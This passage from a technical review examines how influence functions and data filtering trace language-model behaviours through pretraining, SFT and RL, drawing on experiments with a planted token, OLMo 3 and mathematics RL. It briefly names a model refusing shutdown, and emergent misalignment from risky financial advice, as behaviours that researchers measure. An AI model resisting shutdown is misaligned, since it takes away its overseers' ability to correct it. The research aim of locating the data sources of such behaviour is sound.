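After a correction for fluency, the results depended on the seed. The intervals cover 95% uncertainty within one sample of rollouts.

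| Seed | Gradient direction | Gradient size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.486 (0.415 to 0.570) | 0.726 (0.655 to 0.787) |
| 1 | 0.624 (0.548 to 0.700) | 0.524 (0.428 to 0.615) |
| 2 | 0.629 (0.573 to 0.688) | 0.737 (0.684 to 0.789) |

A single run could have supported opposite conclusions, depending on which run was used. Even drawing a new sample from the same seed 1 checkpoint lowered the score for direction from 0.624 to 0.526, which is not clearly different from chance. Nautiyal had required in advance that direction score higher than both chance and gradient size, and none of the seeds met that standard.

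The study covers only one model, one planted word and one RL algorithm, and it did not test EK-FAC or RL-IF. A search for QZXBT would have found nearly all the boosted rollouts, so attribution had little to add. The task was also easier than most real investigations in that the cause was concentrated in a short period and the behaviour had an obvious marker.

#### A signal in individual tokens

Nautiyal found one result that was consistent across seeds. The gradient of the QZXBT tokens alone had cosine similarities of 0.230, 0.114 and 0.295 with a target taken from QZXBT in the model's real responses, but −0.027, 0.002 and −0.111 with an artificial response that began with QZXBT. The query therefore has to resemble the setting in which the behaviour occurs.

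As with toxic sentences in long documents, scoring short passages may therefore work better than scoring whole responses. QZXBT is an unusually favourable case, however, because the model uses the same parameters to read and write the word, and the whole behaviour consists of that one word. A habit such as flattery is spread over a whole response, and nobody has yet shown that the token-level signal is still detectable in such cases.

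## Tracing a behaviour across training stages

Nautiyal planted a behaviour with SFT and strengthened it with RL, so its history was known. Most behaviours of a finished assistant have no such record. Later training stages can weaken a pretraining document's effect on the assistant's answers, and multi-stage influence functions are meant to estimate how much of that effect remains.

### From a pretraining document to a fine-tuned model

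Chen, Si and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Stage Influence Function*, proposed treating fine-tuning as if it penalised distance from the pretrained parameters. Let pretraining end at θ_pt, and suppose fine-tuning finds the θ_ft that minimises

L_ft(θ) + (α/2)‖θ − θ_pt‖²,

where L_ft is the fine-tuning loss and α sets the strength of the penalty. At the minimum the slopes cancel:

∇L_ft(θ_ft) + α(θ_ft − θ_pt) = 0.

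Now suppose a change to the pretraining data moves θ_pt by a small amount δ. The fine-tuned parameters must move by some Δ that keeps the equation true. To first order, (H_ft + αI)Δ = αδ, where H_ft is the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss, so

Δ = α(H_ft + αI)⁻¹ δ.

With α = 1, fine-tuning preserves 1/(9 + 1), or one tenth, of the shift along a direction in which the fine-tuning loss has curvature 9, and all of it along a flat direction. Pretraining data therefore have the most effect on the final model along directions in which the fine-tuning loss has little curvature.

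The ordinary influence formula supplies δ for a pretraining document z. Putting the two steps together gives

df/dε = −∇f(θ_ft)ᵀ α(H_ft + αI)⁻¹ H_pt⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ_pt).

The query gradient comes from the fine-tuned model and the document gradient from the pretrained one. Each further training stage adds another factor like α(H_ft + αI)⁻¹. If RL also had curvature 9 in the first direction and the same α, only a hundredth of the original shift in that direction would remain in the finished assistant.

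Some texts appear in more than one stage. If ε_pt and ε_ft are the extra weights on the same text in pretraining and fine-tuning, the fine-tuned parameters change by

−(H_ft + αI)⁻¹ [ε_ft ∇L_ft(z, θ_ft) + ε_pt α H_pt⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ_pt)].

Deleting the text from the fine-tuning set alone removes only the first term.

Bao and colleagues write the single-document formula without the leading α or the minus sign. Omitting the minus sign is harmless because they measure the answer's negative log-probability, so helpful documents still get positive scores. They drop α because a positive constant does not affect a ranking. (Their appendix also switches between α and α/2 in the penalty, which only rescales α.) But omitting α does change the predicted size of each effect. If α is 10⁻⁴, every prediction is 10,000 times too large.

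### Whether fine-tuning fits the assumption

Ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty and only starts from the pretrained parameters. Chen and colleagues point out that if the fine-tuning loss had a single minimum, training would reach it from any starting point, and the pretraining data would have no influence on the result. They argue that deep networks instead settle in a minimum near the starting point, and that the penalty imitates this.

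How well it imitates this depends on the curvature. For a quadratic loss with curvature c, gradient descent in many small steps multiplies a shift in the starting point by e^(−cs), where s is the sum of the learning rates. The table compares this with the penalty for s = 1 and α = 1:

| Curvature of the fine-tuning loss | Shift that survives with the penalty | Shift that survives gradient descent |
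|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 50% | 37% |
| 9 | 10% | 0.01% |

The two agree in flat directions, but the penalty preserves far too much in steep ones. Adam, a varying learning rate and a non-quadratic loss would each change the third column further.

Bao and colleagues checked the assumption by measuring how much the weights of two models changed during fine-tuning. The change was at most 8% of the size of the original weights, both from BLOOM-560m to BLOOMZ-560m and from Pythia-2.8B to dolly-v2-3b. With α = 10⁻⁴, the penalty would have added 0.0184 to the first model's final training loss of 1.6132 and 0.0047 to the second's 0.8209.

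These numbers show that the models stayed fairly close to their starting points and that a penalty this weak would barely have changed the loss, but they don't show that a shift in the starting point would carry through as the formula predicts. Such a small α also implies that fine-tuning erases nearly all of a shift except in very flat directions. Where the curvature is 0.01, only about 1% of the shift survives. Ordinary training doesn't set α, so the analyst has to choose it, and the estimated size of a document's influence depends on that choice.

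The penalty is unnecessary if fine-tuning freezes the pretrained weights and trains only new ones. Chen and colleagues derive a formula for that case, in which a pretraining example affects the model directly through the frozen weights and indirectly by changing which new weights fit best. LoRA works this way, so this formula could suit many fine-tuning experiments on language models better than the one with the penalty.

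### Tests of multi-stage influence

In 2020 Chen and colleagues tested their estimates by removing single pretraining images and repeating both stages. They pretrained one small network to tell birds from frogs in CIFAR-10, then fine-tuned it on the other eight classes. The correlation between estimated and actual changes in loss was 0.62 when the shared layers were frozen during fine-tuning and 0.40 when they were updated. For another network, pretrained on the digits 0 to 3 and fine-tuned on the other digits with the shared layers frozen, the correlation was 0.47, or 0.17 when the estimates left out the inverse Hessians.

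The estimated influence of the pretraining images was more than twice as large when the second task repeated the first as when it used two different classes. Tripling the number of fine-tuning examples and steps reduced the average score from 0.22 to 0.15. We would expect both results if later training gradually overwrites earlier training.

The evidence for language models is weaker because Bao and colleagues did not retrain them. They had BLOOMZ-560m answer factual questions, such as where a person was born, and tested whether multi-stage influence could find sentences that state the answer. Each question came with a few hundred candidate sentences, including true sources, the top 100 results from a word-matching search, 100 sentences with the same answer and 100 chosen at random.

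With damping of 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁸, the multi-stage score beat word matching, similarity of internal representations, a gradient dot product and the ordinary single-stage score. With damping of 10⁻⁴, it differed only slightly from the single-stage score and the dot product. Even the best method was far from finding every source. The sentences were also a stand-in for the pretraining data. The Wikipedia part of BLOOM's corpus covered 96.81% of the answer entities, but an article about a place does not necessarily mention who was born there.

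The largest model in the paper, dolly-v2-3b, generated the answer that fortune cookies originated in China. According to the Wikipedia article with the highest multi-stage influence, they are not a tradition in China, and Kyoto had a similar cookie in the 19th century. The article is on the right topic but contradicts the answer. It may still have made the wrong answer more likely by mentioning fortune cookies and China together. A search for texts similar in meaning had already chosen the candidates, so we can infer little about the influence score from the topical match.

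### Comparing checkpoints on one query

To trace a behaviour such as the shutdown refusal through a whole training recipe, one could proceed as follows:

1. Measure the behaviour at every checkpoint, by sampling many answers to the same prompts from the base, SFT and RL models. If the refusal rate were 2%, 40% and 43%, most of the increase would have come during SFT. This requires no influence scores.
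2. Fix the completions. Each checkpoint words its answers differently, so influence on its own answers would mix a change in the model with a change in the text. The same refusals and the same consenting answers should serve as queries throughout. Base models may handle an assistant's chat format badly, so it is worth measuring the behaviour with and without that format.
3. State which checkpoint supplies the query gradient, the curvature and the document gradients, because different combinations answer different questions.
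4. Remove the highest-ranked group from its stage, repeat that stage and all later ones, and compare the result with removing a random group of the same size.

The table sets out the main combinations for the third step.

| Question | Query gradient | Curvature | Document gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which pretraining texts support the answer in the base model? | Base | Base, on pretraining data | Base |
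| Which SFT examples support it in the SFT model? | SFT | SFT, on SFT data | SFT |
| Which pretraining texts still support it after SFT? | SFT | Both of the above | Base |
| Which pretraining texts still support it after RL? | RL | Every stage | Base |

Ruis and colleagues took the query gradient from a fine-tuned model and everything else from the base model. This is equivalent to setting α very large, so that every shift carries through fine-tuning in full. For the last row, the curvature of the RL stage is hard even to define, because the rollouts change as the model changes.

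No published study seems to have used influence functions to follow one behaviour through pretraining, SFT and RL. A limited search of system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, also found no such analysis from 2025 or 2026, although developers may have done one without publishing it. Shu and colleagues write that researchers have built separate methods for pretraining and SFT, leaving a "critical gap" at RL. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) applies Bayesian influence functions to a toy model and to Pythia models, which have only been pretrained.

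### Why the scores have different scales

Suppose a story scores 0.09 for the refusal at the base checkpoint and 0.001 at the SFT checkpoint. SFT may have made the story almost irrelevant, but at least four other things could explain the drop.

The probability of the answer may have saturated. For a one-token completion with probability p, a small increase in the token's logit raises its log-probability by 1 − p times that increase. If SFT raises p from 0.10 to 0.99, this factor falls from 0.90 to 0.01. A story with the same effect on the logit would then score 90 times lower.

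The document's gradient may also have changed size. SFT can make a model worse at predicting ordinary web text, which would tend to make the gradients of pretraining documents larger, while the gradients of SFT examples shrink as the model learns them. Normalising the gradients would remove this difference, but it would also remove information about the size of the effect.

Refitting the curvature changes the scale again. If a direction has curvature 10 on pretraining text and 0.1 on the SFT data, the product of the same two gradients along that direction is multiplied by 0.1 in the pretraining analysis and by 10 in the SFT analysis. If each analysis sets its damping as a fraction of the average curvature, the damping changes too.

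Training stages differ in size, so a single example has a different weight in each. With 1.7 billion pretraining sequences and 25,000 SFT examples, removing one SFT example would have 68,000 times the effect of removing one pretraining sequence if both had the same influence per unit of weight.

Rankings within one checkpoint avoid most of these problems. Comparing stages requires a common outcome, such as how much the finished assistant's refusal rate would fall if a given group of texts were left out of one stage.

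### Filtering behaviours out of OLMo 3's SFT data

Rosser and Lee ran retraining tests for the SFT stage in 2026, using behaviours that nobody had planted. They started from the OLMo 3 7B base model and trained a rank-64 LoRA adapter on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the published SFT data. The resulting model roughly imitated the published SFT model. It closed its reasoning properly in 98% of responses, compared with 35% for the base model, but gave a usable assistant-like answer in only 49%, compared with 98% for the published SFT model.

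They chose seven behaviours that seemed to set the SFT model apart from the base model:

- using bold text and other formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning liberal on political questions
- giving answers friendly to the Chinese government
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user.

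For each behaviour, a language model graded answers to 100 questions. Rosser and Lee then ranked the training examples using four methods: EK-FAC, a probe for the behaviour, a comparison of activations before and after SFT, and a language model that read each example. They removed the top 10% or 25% and retrained the adapter from the same base model.

For most behaviours, removing the top-ranked examples was no better at reducing the behaviour than removing random ones. The exception was refusal, where the probe and the language-model judge worked best. The probe also seemed to reduce the use of ethical frameworks, but that run had largely failed to turn the base model into an assistant and scored low on everything else too. In a further test on presenting both sides, the behaviour declined at about the same rate as more data was removed, whether the examples were chosen by the judge or at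 random.

The result for validating feelings is the most surprising. Only 50 of the examples, about 0.2%, combined "valid" with a word such as "feeling" or "concern". The 2,500 removed examples could have included all 50, yet the model still told users that their feelings were valid. This may be partly because the judge was instructed to ignore the topic and look for indirect signs such as deference. Deleting every example with this combination of words would have been a more direct test.

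When Rosser and Lee stripped the bold markers from training documents, the share of answers with bold text did not change either. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, by contrast, rewriting responses changed how often models abstained. Rewriting gave the models many examples of an alternative behaviour, while stripping the markers only removed examples of bold text.

#### A control with known bad data

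To check that the ranking methods could work at all, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Training on the risky advice causes emergent misalignment. They used each ranking to choose half of the mixture to remove, then retrained the model.

| Ranking method | Bad examples among the 6,000 removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 18.72% |
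| Random | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Activations | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0.00% |
| True labels | 6,000 | 0.00% |

The probe and the judge clearly passed this test, so their failure on the broad behaviours needs another explanation. EK-FAC did not clearly pass, because its result differed from random removal by only 1.8 points, with a standard error of about 1.7 points. That standard error is based on 100 answers to each of eight questions and does not include variation between training runs.

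EK-FAC also removed more bad examples than the activation method but left twice as much misalignment. It may have missed the bad examples that mattered most, or the difference may be due to chance variation between training runs. Kowal and colleagues had reduced misalignment substantially with similar scores on other mixtures, so this one control does not rule out EK-FAC for such tasks. But given this control, we can infer little from EK-FAC's results on the seven broad behaviours about where those behaviours came from.

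#### Training on code alone

Rosser and Lee next trained the base model only on coding problems or only on reasoning and science problems. Most of the behaviours still appeared, including the liberal lean and the habit of presenting both sides. Bold formatting and validation of feelings were weaker than after training on the full sample, and refusal did not increase.

They then added the top 25% of examples for refusal, as ranked by the judge or the probe, to the coding data. Refusal returned, at a higher level than in the model trained without the top 10%. Removing a group of examples had therefore weakened refusal, and adding such a group produced it. Goodfire had also removed pairs from OLMo 2's DPO data and so changed when the model refused.

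#### Starting the answer for the base model

A base model often strays from the question, so it may score low on a behaviour because it is not acting as an assistant. Only 14.5% of the OLMo 3 base model's answers were usable as assistant responses. Rosser and Lee therefore began its reasoning with "Okay, " and let it continue, a technique called prefilling. In a separate check, they compared only the usable answers.

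Both changes moved the base model closer to the SFT model overall, and for some behaviours they closed the gap. A clear gap remained for bold formatting, validating feelings and refusal, the three behaviours that coding data had reproduced least well. The prefill did not increase refusal.

They also cut off responses from the published SFT model just before a behaviour appeared and had both the SFT model and the base model continue them. The base model usually showed the behaviour too, except for validating feelings and refusal. This is a generous test of the base model, since the SFT model had already written a beginning that led towards the behaviour.

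#### Objections from readers

One reader of the published experiment pointed out that much of OLMo 3's mid-training data resembles its SFT data, which makes the two stages hard to separate. Rosser and Lee had already repeated some of the tests from the checkpoint before mid-training for this reason. Training from there took four times as long, but the model still acquired mostly the same behaviours. Filtering was somewhat more effective, especially for validating feelings at 10%, but models that scored lower on a behaviour were often worse assistants.

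Another reader proposed that SFT strengthens a whole persona, with traits that come together, and that the cues for this persona are spread through the text in ways people cannot interpret. The same idea could explain the Phantom Transfer results. The respondent agreed that this was a reasonable account of SFT, but thought subtle differences in meaning were a more likely explanation for Phantom Transfer. An expert on Catholicism, for example, might be able to spot these differences.

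The bold-text result drew a more specific challenge from a reader who tried a quick replication. In it, removing the markers did reduce bold text if the edit covered the right data and not only the coding examples. The replication's base model already used bold in 69% of its answers, compared with 29% in the original. The reader warned that the replication could be wrong, but the bold-text result should carry less weight until someone repeats the experiment carefully.

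### Elicited by SFT or taught by it

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations for why filtering failed. The base model may already have had the behaviours as part of an assistant persona, mostly from mid-training, so that SFT only elicited them. Or SFT may have taught them through a weak signal spread over nearly all the examples.

Both explanations predict that no small group of SFT examples will matter much. If 25,000 examples each contributed equally to a behaviour, the top 10% of any ranking would have the same effect as a random 10%, even if the influence estimates were perfect. The failure of filtering therefore does not by itself show that the rankings were wrong.

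The coding-only result does not distinguish between the explanations either. Training on coding solutions written in an assistant's voice could bring out a persona the model already has, but the solutions could also carry faint traces of their author's other habits. *Subliminal Learning* found that such traces did not transfer between models with different base models, so the second explanation is less likely if models from other families wrote OLMo 3's SFT responses.

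The prefill result is more useful because it involves no SFT. A weak signal in the SFT data cannot explain why prefilling a single word makes the base model behave more like the SFT model. Elicitation is the better explanation for the behaviours where the prefill closed the gap between the two models.

Bao and colleagues found what looks like a different kind of elicitation. BLOOM-560m had the right answer among its top three predictions for 5% of factual questions, compared with 46% for BLOOMZ, its fine-tuned version. When asked to fill in a missing word in a sentence instead, the two models scored 25% and 26%. Fine-tuning seems to have taught the model to use facts when answering questions more than it taught new facts, although practice on similar questions may also have helped.

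It is less certain that OLMo 3 learned the behaviours during mid-training. The 100 billion mid-training tokens included instruction data that the SFT set later reused, so deleting an example from SFT could leave related examples in place. But the checkpoint from before mid-training gave usable answers only 0.6% of the time, with or without the prefill, and still developed most of the behaviours after longer SFT. SFT may have taught that model more, or general web text may have supplied the persona. When trained on coding data alone, this checkpoint reproduced the behaviours less fully, which suggests that mid-training strengthened them. A clearer test would repeat mid-training without the instruction data and then run the same SFT.

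Refusal fits neither explanation, because the model learned it during SFT from examples that the probe and the judge could find. The model's tendency to validate feelings remains unexplained. The continuation test suggests that the model learned it during SFT, but removing the supposed sources from the main run had no effect.

### Reinforcement learning after a known pretraining mixture

The same question arises for RL, and here one experiment controlled the pretraining data directly. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, trained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch on mathematical text and up to three sets of worked problems. Each set had a recognisable format:

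- TinyGSM has solutions written as short programs.
- OpenMathInstruct1 also uses code, in a different style.
- OpenMathInstruct2 has solutions in ordinary language.

They then ran RL on school mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Because the formats were distinct, they could count how often the model followed each one without computing any influence scores.

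RL made a 150-million-parameter model trained on all three sets write almost only TinyGSM-style programs within the first pass through the RL problems. Its accuracy rose most during that switch. The chance that at least one of 64 attempts was correct fell slightly by the end, so the model had become more reliable but less varied. A stronger penalty for moving away from the original model preserved some answers in ordinary language at about the same accuracy.

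The format that dominated after RL was not always the most common one beforehand. In one model, pretrained on four passes over OpenMathInstruct1, 62% of the initial answers used that dataset's format and 28% used TinyGSM's, yet the model converged on the TinyGSM format, which was more accurate. When Zhao and colleagues increased the number of passes to eight, the base model's mix of answers was similar and TinyGSM-style answers were still more accurate, but the model converged on the OpenMathInstruct1 format and overall accuracy fell.

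This comparison changes the pretraining data and repeats the later stage, as the counterfactual requires. It also shows a weakness in tracing behaviour from checkpoint to checkpoint. The extra copies barely changed how often the base model used each format, but they reversed the outcome of RL. An influence estimate for the base model's answers could be correctly small and give no sign of the large effect that appeared later. A linear multi-stage estimate could also fail to capture that effect, because RL switched abruptly from one format to another.

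The outcome also depended on scale. A model with 1 billion parameters, trained on the same three sets, moved towards ordinary language, even though this was its least common format. Influence scores from a small model may therefore identify the wrong pretraining data for a larger one. All the models were still tiny by current standards, were trained on unusually mathematical data and skipped a separate SFT stage. A solution format is also much easier to count than an attitude to being shut down.

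#### When RL adds something new

RL with a right-or-wrong reward can only reinforce an answer the model sometimes produces. If an answer has a probability of 0.5%, a group of 16 rollouts has about an 8% chance of containing it. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) tested how much this restricts what RL can teach. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues used fine-tuning to raise or lower the probability of a chosen answer, then ran RL with different rewards.

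RL can do more than amplify complete answers that are already common. On one mathematics competition problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the right answer 3.92% of the time, and RL with a right-or-wrong reward raised this only to 10.2%. When the reward also included partial credit for five intermediate results, accuracy rose to 92.2%, and some of the solutions took a different route from the reference solution.

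The example is narrow, though, because it concerns a single problem that the model could already solve occasionally. After Clay and colleagues had trained the model to avoid the correct answer, even the detailed reward left accuracy at 0%, although the model learned to earn partial credit. The five rewarded steps also gave the model a lot of information about the solution. In such a case, the design of the reward partly explains the final behaviour, and an influence function that scores only training texts would leave it out.
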